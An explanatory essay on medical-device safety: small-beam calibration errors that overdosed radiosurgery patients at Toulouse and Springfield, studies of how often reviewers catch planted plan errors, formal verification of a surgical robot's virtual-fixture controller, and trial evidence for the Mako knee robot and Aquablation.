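Before the software can calculate anything, a physicist has to measure how much dose the machine delivers in beams of different sizes. The usual detector is an ionisation chamber, a small cavity in which radiation produces an electric current. The chamber averages the dose over its whole volume, so the reading is too low if any part of the chamber extends beyond the even, central part of the beam.

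The Novalis accelerator at Toulouse could shape beams as small as 6 by 6 mm, and Brainlab's procedure required an ionisation chamber of at most 0.03 cm³ for some measurements. According to the *Note de synthèse sur les surexpositions au Centre Hospitalier Universitaire de Toulouse* (2007) by IRSN, the French radiation protection institute that investigated the errors, the centre used a Farmer chamber of 0.65 cm³, about twenty times the limit. The chamber's sensitive part was 23.1 mm long, so a 6 mm beam would have exposed only about a quarter of it. Its readings were too low for all beams smaller than 36 by 36 mm, and too low by a factor of about three for the smallest.

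A low reading leads to a high dose, because the software calculates the beam's output as

output = dose wanted ÷ measured dose per unit of output

Suppose a narrow beam delivers 0.6 Gy per unit, but the chamber reads 0.2. For a dose of 20 Gy, the software then calculates 100 units instead of 33, and the patient receives 60 Gy. Most patients received a smaller overdose, because the excess depended on the beam sizes in each plan. In the 33 patients treated for brain metastases, the overdose averaged 61% and ranged from 6% to 227%.

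IRSN's second report, *Accident de radiochirurgie stéréotaxique au Centre Hospitalier Universitaire de Toulouse* (2008), found the clearest harm in 36 patients treated for neuromas, which are benign nerve tumours. They already had far more nerve damage than this treatment normally causes, and the damage correlated with the dose to the facial and trigeminal nerves. IRSN found no link between the overdoses and any of the deaths among the patients. The danger was greatest for targets of about 5 cm³. A sphere of that volume is about 21 mm across, small enough for the chamber to mismeasure the beam but probably large enough for a good deal of healthy tissue around it to receive a high dose.

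The patients' doctors could not easily have traced the damage to the machine. The standard check of the dose to the brain stem showed no significant increase. IRSN recommended that planners also count the trigeminal nerve among the organs at risk. It thought that an abnormal rate of side effects would probably have alerted people to the problem, but only after three to five years.

Brainlab was the first to find the error, when it compared data files from hospitals that used its equipment in April 2007 and noticed an anomaly in those from Toulouse. It told the hospital on 17 April, and treatment stopped the next day. *Eléments d'analyse et recommandations sur l'accident de radiothérapie* (2008), by France's social affairs inspectorate (IGAS) and nuclear safety authority (ASN), describes the discovery as fortuitous.

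The main account of the Springfield overdoses is the hospital's own. CoxHealth (2010) believed that its chief physicist had chosen the wrong chamber to measure the beams in 2004, but it did not name the chamber's model. The New York Times' *The Radiation Boom* (2010) reports that the physicist did not realise that the small beams needed a different calibration from the larger ones used in ordinary radiotherapy. Half of the 152 patients received at least 10% more than the prescribed dose, and those patients received about 50% more on average.

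The error lasted until September 2009, when a second physicist was trained on the system and questioned the original calibration. Springfield had kept its faulty figures for more than two years after Brainlab discovered a similar fault at Toulouse. The hospital measured the beams again, but its results for beams of 1.1 cm or less remained in doubt until an outside physics group helped resolve the uncertainty.

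It is unclear whether the overdoses at Springfield killed anyone. *Some patients overexposed to radiation*, an Associated Press report (Wall, 2010), gives 48 deaths among the 76 overdosed patients and 90 among all 152, which leaves 42 among the other 76. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The two groups also differed in tumour size, and many patients had a poor prognosis from the start.

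### Why the routine checks passed

Hospitals regularly measure a machine's output and compare it with a baseline. Suppose the chamber registers only a fraction c of the true dose. If the true dose was D₀ when the physicist set the baseline and is D₁ today, the comparison gives

cD₁ ÷ cD₀ = D₁ ÷ D₀

The fraction c cancels out, so if the machine hasn't changed, the result is 1 whether the chamber registers the whole dose or a third of it. The test is good at detecting drift in the machine, but it can't reveal that the baseline was wrong. ROBODOC's safety volume was open to the same common-cause error, with a registration in place of a chamber. The error also fits Wall's report that the Springfield staff who periodically checked the machine used the same tool as the original physicist and found no problem.

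The checks at Toulouse failed for a different reason, as they used only wide beams and the error affected only beams less than 36 mm across. French rules specified tests with beams of at least 70 by 70 mm, which are wide enough for a Farmer chamber to read correctly. IRSN confirmed that the centre had carried out these checks on schedule since April 2006, and the results were accurate for wide beams. The acceptance tests with the manufacturer did not include a separate measurement of dose in small beams either.

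Several people could have caught the mistake during installation. A Brainlab engineer was on site, and a cancer centre in Nantes had just installed the same equipment. IGAS and ASN found that the Toulouse team hadn't consulted more experienced centres enough and was working to tight deadlines that the project's promoters had set themselves. The hospital wrongly believed that Brainlab shared responsibility for verifying the measurements, so each side assumed the other had checked them.

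Comparing hospitals exposed the error, but such a comparison works only if most of the other hospitals are right. IRSN collected the calibration figures that all Novalis users had for another attachment, a cone that produces a 4 mm beam. They ranged from 0.4 to 0.68, so the highest was 70% above the lowest. Toulouse's figure was near the average, although its detector was too wide for that beam as well. Nobody could say which hospital was right, and IRSN recommended that hospitals stop using the 4 mm cones until there was a validated way to calibrate them.

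### When the order is wrong

The doctors' orders at Toulouse were correct. In a radiosurgery case reported to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the machine received a wrong instruction at the last step before treatment.

On 2 July 2009 a patient had Gamma Knife treatment for several brain metastases at the Gamma Knife Center of the Pacific. According to NRC (2009), the physician's written order correctly specified 24 Gy to seven sites through an 8 mm collimator (the part that sets the width of the beams). The staff treated the first two sites with an 18 mm collimator, then noticed the mistake and changed the collimator. An 18 mm beam covers about five times the area of an 8 mm one, so healthy tissue around both tumours received radiation meant only for the tumours, and the centre reported a treatment to the wrong site.

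In a second case, the physician's order was wrong. Pennsylvania DEP (2024), the state's environmental protection department, lists it among reportable events in ordinary radiotherapy, which takes many sessions. The physician prescribed the higher of two doses to the wrong side of the mouth, outlined that side on the scan, and approved the plan. The prescription, outline and plan all agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Once the error was discovered, the team added six sessions so that the correct side received enough radiation. Radiosurgery may take only one session, which would leave no chance to make up the dose this way.

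Official counts probably understate mistaken orders, because NRC counts an incident as a "medical event" only if the dose given differs from the dose prescribed. If a physician prescribes treatment to the wrong side and the patient receives exactly that, the mistake is hard to fit into this definition. Some wrong-site reports plainly involve errors in carrying out the order. In Rhode Island in 2020, for example, staff found at the end of a Gamma Knife treatment that the screws holding the patient's head had moved, according to NRC's *Agreement State Report*.

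### How many planted errors reviewers notice

Colleagues review the plan before or soon after treatment starts. Physicians do this at chart rounds, usually a weekly meeting, and a physicist separately reviews each plan before treatment. Researchers have tested both checks by planting errors.

In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) added 20 flawed treatment plans to those reviewed at their department's weekly meetings. The physicians noticed 55% of them. With so few plans, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The physicians spent an average of 75 seconds on each case, according to an accompanying editorial, *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020). They caught 75% of the flawed plans in the first half hour and 25% in the last. Fatigue is a plausible reason for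 the drop, but the numbers are small enough that chance may have played a part.

More physicians learned of the experiment as it ran, and detection rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four, so ordinary performance may be closer to the lower figure. On the other hand, most of the planted errors were in palliative cases, which the physicians may have reviewed less carefully.

For the physicists' review, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock charts. They chose errors that had scored highest for frequency and severity in real incident reports. Eight physicists took part, and at least six reviewed each chart. They caught 67% of the errors overall, but the rate varied greatly with the type of error. (The isocentre is the point at which the beams are aimed.)

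| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre on the artificial X-ray used for positioning | 93% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% |
| Invalid quality-assurance result | 85% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning system | 38% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% |

Reviewers did well when two documents disagreed. A plan based on the wrong scan may contain no such disagreement, since the software calculates everything else from that scan. The 0% figure comes from only a handful of reviews, and the true rate could be as high as 39%. But *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023) similarly found that every physicist who reviewed plans with slices missing from the CT scan overlooked the gap. One radiation therapist in the same tests pointed out every fault aloud, then became distracted and approved all the scans anyway.

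Physics review caught a smaller share of errors in real incidents than in the mock charts. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined three years of serious near misses at one institution. Of the 125 errors that reached the physicists' review and could have been caught there, 47 (38%) were. Physicists taking part in an experiment probably look harder than usual, which may explain much of the difference. The incident records are also biased, because staff may not report an error that a colleague corrects at once.

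As software takes over more of treatment planning, people enter fewer numbers, but the rest of the plan depends on those numbers. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used a system that automatically outlines the organs and plans prostate treatment after someone enters the prescription and the safety margin around the target. They produced plans for 20 patients, deliberately entering wrong values for five. Five physicists then reviewed all 20 plans.

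Most of the physicists noticed when the prescription was 66 Gy instead of 60. Court and colleagues report a detection rate of 80%, although it seems to be about 70% by their own counts (four of the five physicists in the first batch and three in the second). Two physicists never checked the margins. The other three flagged every wrong margin, but also flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct ones, so their warnings would have been little help in a clinic.

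The plans with margins that were too small met their dose goals because the software checked those goals against the target it had been given. On the correct target, the dose that covers 98% of the prostate area fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57. Court and colleagues tried adding the words "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the affected outlines and having a second program draw a comparison margin, but neither aid helped. Different programs draw the same margin slightly differently, so an independent check can also raise false alarms.

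### Matching the remedy to the error

To check execution, an outside audit centre sends a hospital a phantom or a set of detectors, the hospital irradiates them as it would a patient, and the centre reads the dose with its own equipment. The measurement doesn't depend on the hospital's chamber, so an audit with small beams would very probably have exposed the errors at Toulouse and Springfield. An audit with wide beams would have missed the Toulouse error, as the required checks did. IRSN recommended national comparisons between hospitals, acceptance tests at the beam sizes used on patients, and planning software that comes with typical factory data instead of blank tables.

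Auditors also need a reliable reference. After Toulouse, the French authorities set up a working group on small beams. In December 2008 the group concluded that hospitals' estimates of beam strength varied significantly and that there was no agreement on the best detector (Huet, 2021). IRSN had also pointed out that there were no national or international protocols for calibrating such beams (ASN, *Délibération n° 2009-DL-0009*, 2009).

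Recalculating the dose with a second program is also a check on execution, as long as the program doesn't use the hospital's faulty measurements. At Toulouse, a program using typical figures for that model of accelerator could have given a dose that differed from the planning software's by a factor of three. Staff can also measure the radiation leaving the patient with a detector on the far side of the body and compare it with a prediction. This can catch a wrong dose or a patient out of position, as long as the prediction doesn't rely on the faulty calibration. In single-session radiosurgery, it helps only if the staff see the result in time to stop the beam.

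Neither method would flag a plan for the wrong side of the mouth. Hospitals often measure a plan on the machine before treatment, and *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* notes that this is reputed to be a weaker check than peer review. Which check is stronger depends on the error, since colleagues in a meeting may notice a wrong target but can't see that a chamber was too large.

To check the instructions given to the machine, Chera and colleagues want peer review before planning begins, when the team has only the scan, the outlines and the prescription to review. At Northwell Health, where one of them works, reviewers asked for changes in 28% of nearly 12,000 cases over five years. About a third of the changes concerned the outlines, and another third concerned mismatches between the outlines and the prescription. Many of the changes may have reflected differences of judgement, so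 28% isn't an error rate. Early review is particularly valuable in radiosurgery because a patient may have only one session, which could be over before a meeting held in the first week of treatment.

A much smaller remedy concerns trigeminal neuralgia, a facial pain disorder that doctors can treat by irradiating a nerve on the painful side. *Simple laterality check for trigeminal neuralgia radiosurgery* proposes checking whether the target's left–right coordinate is positive or negative, which takes less than a minute, and asking the patient which side hurts. The coordinate shows only which side the plan will treat. The patient's answer can reveal that the order names the wrong side, because it doesn't depend on the paperwork.

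Checklists can help with both questions, depending on what is on them. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (2022), a checklist for automatically generated plans raised the share of physicists who detected a wrongly scaled dose from 25% to 75%. It also raised the share who noticed that the dose to the target didn't match the prescription from 50% to 100%. Only 17% of residents using the checklist noticed that mismatch, so a checklist is of limited use to someone who lacks the experience to judge its items.

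Automated plan checks are best at finding inconsistencies between records. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that software could catch 29% of the errors in their institution's records and 64% of those in an international database. One hospital introduced such a program in February 2015. According to *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation*, mistakes in the reference dose fell by 67% over the next six months, but prescription errors remained common because staff still copied the prescription by hand. Physicists found about the same total number of errors each day as before.

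*Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* (2025) describes a newer kind of program that flags prescriptions out of line with normal practice. It could catch a misplaced decimal point, but probably not a left-right mix-up, because treating either side is normal.

Extra checks help less if they all miss the same errors. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* estimates that a physicist's check is at most 60% effective and recommends using several methods together. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors would let 16% through if they failed independently, but 40% if they missed the same ones. Court and colleagues' physicists therefore preferred to prevent wrong entries in the first place. They proposed that the planning system fill in each hospital's usual margins and warn anyone who changes them. The developers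 are building both features, but nobody has yet tested how many errors the features will prevent.

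## Acrobot and Mako: the surgeon cuts and the robot enforces the boundary

Acrobot and Mako are robots for knee replacement. The surgeon and the robot both hold the cutter while it cuts, whereas in radiosurgery the staff leave the room before the machine starts. The surgeon can move the cutter freely inside the region that the plan marks for removal, and the robot's motors resist at the edge of that region. This is Level 1 on the 2017 scale. ROBODOC's safety volume was also a virtual boundary, but it could only stop an automatic cutter.

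The idea of a virtual fixture comes from remote manipulation. In 1993 Louis Rosenberg, an engineer working at a US Air Force laboratory, proposed adding artificial surfaces and forces to what an operator sees and feels while controlling a distant robot arm. He compared them to a ruler. A ruler makes it easier to draw a straight line, but the person drawing still decides how fast to go and when to stop.

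Brian Davies and his colleagues at Imperial College London used the same principle to cut bone with a robot they called Acrobot, short for "active constraint robot". *The Acrobot® system for total knee replacement*, by Jakopec, Harris and colleagues, describes how the surgeon plans the operation on a CT scan and then guides a small robot mounted on a larger positioning device. The controller confines the cutter to a region defined beforehand. Registration relies on the patient's own anatomy, as in the pinless version of ROBODOC. According to REF's *Acrobot*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, Imperial formed a company in 1999 to develop the robot, and surgeons had used it on patients by 2002.

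Acrobot needed the leg clamped to a frame, but Mako, which the American company Stryker acquired in 2013, follows the leg as it moves. Staff pin markers to the femur and tibia, a camera tracks the markers, and the software moves the boundary with the bone. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* (August 2026) calls Mako the most widely used system of its kind and reports that surgeons now use robotic assistance in 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia.

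### Slowing the tool near the edge

If the robot did nothing until the tool reached the boundary, it would have to stop the tool instantly. A common solution is a slowing zone just inside the boundary, where the controller removes a growing share of the outward motion:

v′ = v − (1 − d/D)·(v·n)·n

Here v is the velocity the surgeon's push would produce, and v′ is the velocity the robot allows. D is the width of the slowing zone and d is the tool's distance from the boundary. The arrow n has length 1 and points straight out through the boundary, so v·n is the tool's outward speed. The rule applies only when the tool is in the zone and moving outwards.

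Suppose the zone is 2 mm wide and the tool is 0.5 mm from the edge. The robot removes 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%, of the outward speed. If the surgeon's push would move the tool outwards at 20 mm per second and sideways at 10, the robot reduces the outward speed to 5 mm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At the edge, the outward speed is zero and the tool can only slide along the boundary. If the surgeon pushed steadily and the controller reacted instantly, the tool would never reach the edge, because the remaining distance would halve every 0.07 seconds.

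Real controllers take time to measure, calculate and act. At 20 mm per second, a tool travels 1 mm during a delay of 50 milliseconds. If a tool is sliding parallel to the boundary, 0.5 mm inside it, the controller has no outward motion to remove. If the surgeon then turns the tool outwards at 20 mm per second, it can be 0.5 mm past the boundary before the controller responds. Widening the slowing zone wouldn't help, because the tool was already well inside the zone. The designer has to shorten the delay, limit the speed, or have the controller allow for how the tool could move before the next response.

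### The corner that let the tool through

Engineers at Johns Hopkins University had these problems with an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) describes its three main parts: a Neuromate robot arm, a navigation system that tracks optical markers, and software for displaying medical images. The robot converts the force of the surgeon's hand on the tool into velocity. Before the operation, the surgeon sets up planes around the work area, and the tool may go anywhere on the inner side of all of them.

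The first controller slowed all motion near a plane. In experiments this kept the tool inside the boundary, but it also slowed the surgeon when moving away from it. The designers therefore switched to the subtractive rule given above. They noticed that the calculation became irregular where planes met at acute angles, but did not know whether this mattered in practice.

Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, tried to prove that the new controller was safe. A test tries one set of movements at a time, whereas a proof covers every movement the model allows. Their model combined the controller's separate decisions with equations for the tool's continuous motion, and the surgeon's force could change in any direction at each decision. They wanted to establish

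safe → [ctrl] safe

where "safe" means that the tool is not past any of the planes, and "ctrl" is the controller running together with the tool's motion. The formula means that a tool that starts in a safe place will still be in a safe place at every later moment, whatever the surgeon does.

Their first model assumed that the controller responded instantly, and under that assumption they proved that a single plane was safe. The real system could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. Once they included this delay, a fast enough tool could cross the whole slowing zone between two decisions. For a 2 mm zone, that speed is about 110 mm per second.

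They redesigned the controller to look ahead. At each decision it calculated the tool's future distance from the plane:

d(t) = d₀ + G(f₀ − k)t + ½G·r·t²

In this formula, d₀ is the tool's current distance from the plane, f₀ is the force at right angles to the plane (negative if it pushes towards the plane), r is the rate at which that force is changing, G converts force into speed, and k is the correction the controller chooses. Kouskoulas and colleagues listed seven kinds of movement. In four, the tool would not cross the plane before the next decision, so the controller did not change the movement. In the other three, it chose a k that let the tool touch the plane but not cross it. For example, a steady push that moved the tool at 40 mm per second from 0.5 mm away would carry it about 0.2 mm past the plane in 18.2 milliseconds, so the controller would cut the speed to about 27 mm per second.

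This version was provably safe for one plane. When they tried to extend the proof to several planes, it failed and produced a counterexample.

The flaw is easiest to see in two dimensions, with the tool in the corner between a floor and a wall that leans over it, meeting at an angle of 60 degrees. The surgeon pushes down at 10 mm per second and towards the corner at 5 mm per second. The controller first removes the downward motion to keep the tool out of the floor, which leaves 5 mm per second towards the corner. That would take the tool through the wall, so the controller next removes the part of the motion at right angles to the wall. The remaining motion is along the wall, which slopes down into the corner, so the tool goes through the floor at about 2.2 mm per second even though the controller had already corrected for the floor.

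Reversing the order of the corrections doesn't help. The surgeon's original push points very slightly away from the wall, so the controller makes no correction for the wall. The correction for the floor then sends the tool through the wall.

A change that made the robot more pleasant to use introduced this flaw. The early experiments used the older rule, so they could not have revealed it. The proof attempt shows that the tool can escape, but not how often a surgeon would push it into such a corner in this way.

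### Why the corrected controller holds

The corrected controller goes back to slowing the whole motion. For each plane, it calculates a factor between 0 and 1 that would keep the tool on the safe side until the next decision, and it scales the motion by the smallest of these factors. In the corner described above, the smallest factor is 0, so the tool stops. The extra slowing near a plane now applies only when the tool is heading mainly towards that plane, so it no longer affects a tool that is moving away, which was the original complaint.

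This works because every point on the slowed path lies on a straight line between the starting point and the matching point on the full-speed path. If both of those points are on the safe side of a flat plane, so is everything between them. Slowing the tool to protect one plane therefore can't push it through another. Subtraction could, because it changes the tool's direction.

The drawback is that the tool no longer slides as easily along the boundary. If a surgeon pushes diagonally into it, the tool stops and the surgeon has to change direction. Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides describe contact with this boundary as sticky.

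The finished proof covers any number of planes in any position in three dimensions. It has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, which a laptop checked in 70 minutes. In Medical Xpress (2013), Platzer and Kouskoulas suggested that the technique could give regulators more assurance than the most rigorous testing. This is plausible for a flaw like the one in the corner, because testers could easily miss the combination of angle and push that causes it.

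### There is no patient in the model

The proof is about a point and some planes. It doesn't cover whether the planes are in the right place in the patient, so it would still be valid if the registration were wrong. The model also leaves out tissue that moves after the scan.

The model also assumes perfect sensing. If the measured position of the tip is wrong by 0.5 mm, the tip can end up 0.5 mm past the boundary even when the controller does what the proof requires. A designer can allow for this error and for the width of the cutter by moving the planes inwards. But the proof covers only the tip, so the tool's shaft could still press on something outside the planes.

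A less obvious assumption is that the force from the surgeon's hand changes at a steady rate between decisions, and that the controller is given that rate in advance. A real controller has to estimate it from earlier readings. The estimate will probably be good most of the time, since decisions are only 18.2 milliseconds apart, but the force could change abruptly if the tool broke through a layer of bone.

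The arm must also turn force into velocity almost perfectly, and no decision may take longer than the stated maximum. The proof covers the controller's design, but a programmer could still make a mistake in the code. *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems*, a set of slides, lists a separate proof that parts of a surgical robot's software exchange data without corrupting it.

Flat planes match anatomy only roughly. Li, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots*, built boundaries from a mesh of small triangles that follows the shape of the patient's anatomy. Their software could process a mesh of almost a million triangles 180 times a second. In skull-cutting experiments with a remotely controlled robot, the boundary made the cutting path more accurate and improved depth control. However, this evidence is experimental. The straight-line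 argument above also would not apply to a curved boundary, because a line between two safe points can pass through a bulge.

Other researchers have since applied formal methods to surgical controllers, including Ayub and Hasan (2017) in *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* presents a controller for surgery on a beating heart, with a proof that the tool stays within allowed limits of distance and orientation relative to the heart.

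That proof uses a barrier function, a quantity that stays positive as long as the tool is safe. A controller can enforce a boundary by limiting how fast this quantity falls. If the quantity is the distance d to the boundary, the controller typically lets the tool approach no faster than α·d, where α is a constant. With α at 10 per second, a tool 0.5 mm away may approach at up to 5 mm per second, the same speed as in the slowing-zone example. But the controller can look for a velocity that satisfies the limits for all the boundaries at once, so that correcting for one boundary doesn't undo the correction for another.

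*Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) applies this method to robotic tumour removal and criticises approaches based on virtual fixtures for lacking formal safety guarantees. That criticism is too sweeping, given the 2013 Johns Hopkins proof. Like that proof, the newer method depends on an arm that reliably follows velocity commands.

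### Better alignment, similar knees

Surgeons first tested Acrobot's boundary against conventional surgery in partial knee replacement, in which they resurface only the worn side of the joint. Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, randomised 27 patients (28 knees) and measured the angle between femur and tibia on CT scans. All 13 Acrobot knees were within 2 degrees of the plan, compared with 6 of the 15 conventional knees. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand trials, so the gain in accuracy is convincing despite the small numbers. The Acrobot operations took a few minutes longer, according to *Robot assisted surgery more accurate than conventional surgery* (2006). The more accurately aligned knees showed only a trend towards better function in the first three months.

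In *Seven year follow up of a PRCT*, Henckel, Alsop and colleagues (2012) examined the 11 patients left in each group of the same trial. On the version of the Oxford knee score they used, where 12 is the best possible result, the Acrobot group averaged 14 and the conventional group 24. Two other scores also favoured the robot. Surgeons had replaced three of the 15 conventional implants because of pain, and one of the 13 Acrobot implants after an injury.

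This is encouraging but weak evidence. With so few patients, chance could easily explain the difference in repeat surgery. Henckel and colleagues also compared the scores with a paired t-test, which is meant for matched pairs, but the patients were in two separate groups. Davies and Cobb, who had developed the robot, were co-authors. On the other hand, the scores leave out the three painful knees that surgeons had already replaced, which makes conventional surgery look better than it was.

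*Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (2017) describes a randomised trial of Mako for partial knee replacement in 139 patients. The robot group had more accurately placed implants and did better in a gait analysis. But the two groups received different types of implant, so the robot may not explain all of the difference in how they walked.

RACER-Knee, a British trial of total knee replacement published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same type of implant. It randomised 339 patients at ten hospitals. All 33 surgeons had used Mako before, according to the commentary *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026). Patients did not know which operation they had received. Mako patients have two small cuts on the shin, so the other patients got matching ones, unless the surgeon used a slightly longer main incision for everyone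 (University of Warwick, *RACER Information for Participants*).

Mako was more accurate, with the alignment of the leg differing from the plan by 2.0 degrees on average, compared with 2.8 degrees after conventional surgery. But the trial found no benefit in its main outcome, the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when people are less aware of their artificial joint. HealthDay (2026) gives averages of 49.2 with Mako and 50.2 without. After adjustment, the score was 1.5 points higher with conventional surgery, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points higher to 4.5 points lower. The trial therefore ruled out the 12-point benefit it was designed to detect, but not a small one.

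Pain, walking ability and the likelihood of another operation were also similar at one year. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event. Robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more. Stryker paid the extra costs of the robotic surgery but, according to the University of Warwick, had no part in analysing the results.

Mako does somewhat better in pooled studies. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* combined mostly non-randomised studies and included only two randomised trials. *Efficacy of MAKO robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty* found better alignment and knee scores but no significant difference in pain, range of movement or awareness of the joint. RACER-Knee is the stronger evidence on function because randomisation and masking make it less likely that patient selection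 or patients' expectations affected the result.

One year is too short to judge how long an implant lasts, and the RACER-Knee team plans to follow its patients for ten years. HealthDay's *AAOS* (2024) reports on 9,220 American patients with cementless knee implants. Within two years, 1.16% of those who had robotic surgery needed a revision, compared with 1.30% of the others. This study was not randomised and covered robotic assistance in general, so it is weak evidence about Mako.

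At least two things could explain why better accuracy did not help. The average gain of 0.8 degrees may be too small to feel, or the planned position may not have been the best one for the patient. Surgeons in RACER-Knee chose their own approach to alignment, and Edward Davis, one of the trial's two leaders, said that surgeons need a better understanding of the ideal position for each patient. If he is right, Mako's main problem is that surgeons don't know well enough what position to instruct it to achieve, and a more accurate robot would not solve that.

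### What the surgeon's hand can correct

A surgeon using Mako instructs the robot through a plan that fixes where the cutter may go, then guides the cutter by hand within those limits. The surgeon can change course at any moment, for example by stopping or steering around a ligament in the cutter's path, even if the plan doesn't account for it.

However, the surgeon can correct a boundary error by hand in only one direction. They can leave bone that the plan would remove, but they can't cut past the boundary without changing the plan or switching to another tool. Suppose a registration error has shifted the region 3 mm to the left. On the right side, the cutter stops 3 mm too early, and the surgeon may notice bone that should have been removed. On the left, the cutter meets no resistance at the intended edge, so a surgeon who relies on resistance to know when to stop gets no warning and can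 remove 3 mm of healthy bone.

The surgeon can't see the boundary in the wound, because the bone looks the same on both sides of it. A screen that shows the boundary is not an independent check, for the same reason that ROBODOC's monitor is not. With a tracked probe, the surgeon can touch a fixed mark on the bone to check whether a marker has slipped since registration, and can touch other parts of the bone to check the registration itself, as with ROBODOC.

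Relying on an invisible boundary is less risky in the knee than at the base of the skull. In the knee, the surgeon can see much of the bone, measure a cut, and try an implant for fit before fixing it in place. At the base of the skull, the boundary may protect a nerve or an artery still hidden behind bone, which the surgeon might not see until the tool has gone too far.

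## Aquablation: from a contour the surgeon draws to one the software proposes

ROBODOC, Acrobot and Mako cut bone, which keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Aquablation removes soft tissue from the prostate, which can shift or change shape when instruments press on it. The surgeon therefore makes the plan during the operation, on live ultrasound, and a robot then cuts along it with a jet of salt water.

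Aquablation uses a robotic waterjet to treat benign prostatic hyperplasia (BPH), a non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate that squeezes the urethra and makes it hard to pass urine. In the standard operation, transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), the surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and shaves tissue away with an electrically heated wire loop, choosing each cut by eye. The Californian company PROCEPT BioRobotics makes the Aquablation robot. Its first version, AquaBeam, received US approval in December 2017, according to *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery*.

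### Setting the contour

The surgeon first inspects the bladder through a cystoscope, a thin telescope that passes along the urethra, and then slides in the handpiece that carries the water nozzle. A locked arm holds the handpiece still. An ultrasound probe in the rectum shows the prostate and the nozzle in the same image. The surgeon must align the probe with the handpiece, because the robot converts positions on the image into nozzle movements. This form of registration needs no earlier scan.

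Planning uses two views. In the cross-section, the surgeon sets the angle through which the jet will sweep and the depth to which it will cut. In the lengthwise view, the surgeon marks where cutting should start and end, and shapes the contour in between. FDA (2024) gives the limits as 225 degrees and 24.3 mm. Small changes in depth matter. Ignoring the width of the handpiece, a jet that sweeps 225 degrees at a depth of 20 mm clears

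(225/360) × π × 20² ≈ 785 mm²

of each cross-section. At 22 mm it clears 950 mm², or 21% more.

*Integrated management strategies for benign prostatic hyperplasia* lists the bladder neck, the external sphincter (the muscle that holds urine in) and the ejaculatory ducts as the structures that the surgeon plans around. The ducts open at the verumontanum, a small mound in the wall of the urethra, and the plan includes a protection zone for it.

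On AquaBeam, the surgeon authorises the plan by pressing a button on the motor unit. The nozzle then rotates and moves lengthwise by itself. Afterwards the surgeon can order another pass or end the treatment. The surgeon watches the cutting on ultrasound, and FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for AQUABEAM System* includes a way to monitor progress in its definition of this type of device. A urologist interviewed in Urology Times' *Expert discusses AI and Aquablation for treating BPH* said that surgeons make minor adjustments during cutting, for example if the jet is too powerful in one area. The system has a foot pedal, though FDA's 2024 document does not explain how the surgeon uses it to halt the jet.

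The ultrasound image shows well whether the jet stays inside the contour, but it is a poor check on the contour itself, because the surgeon drew the contour from the same image. If the surgeon misread the image and placed the verumontanum 5 mm from its true position, the cutting will still look correct on the screen. The cystoscope is a more independent check because it shows the verumontanum directly.

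### Waterjet against wire loop

The main evidence comes from WATER, a randomised trial that compared Aquablation with TURP. *WATER versus WATER II 2-Year Update* reports that the trial enrolled men aged 45 to 80 with moderate to severe symptoms and prostates of 30 to 80 cm³, at 17 centres between November 2015 and December 2016. The trial was double-blind, although the operating surgeon had to know which method was used. *A novel robotic procedure for bladder outlet obstruction*, an editorial, gives the group sizes as 116 for Aquablation and 65 for TURP.

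The figures below come from three reviews. *Treatment Algorithm for Management of Benign Prostatic Obstruction* gives the operating times, the figures on ejaculation and the three-year results. *Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH* gives the safety measure, and *A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation in Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Care* gives the five-year results. The symptom score runs from 0 to 35, and higher scores mean worse symptoms.

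| Outcome | Aquablation | TURP |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 33 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Time spent removing tissue | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Complications counted in the main safety measure | 26% | 42% |
| Loss of ejaculation | 10% | 36% |
| Fall in symptom score at three years | 14.4 points | 13.9 points |
| Fall in symptom score at five years | 15.1 points | 13.2 points |
| Retreatment by three years | 4.3% | 1.5% |
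| Further BPH treatment by five years | 6% | 12.3% |

Aquablation relieved symptoms about as well as TURP, and far more men could still ejaculate afterwards. In the Aquablation group, 7% of men had lasting ejaculation problems, erection problems or incontinence, compared with 25% in the TURP group.

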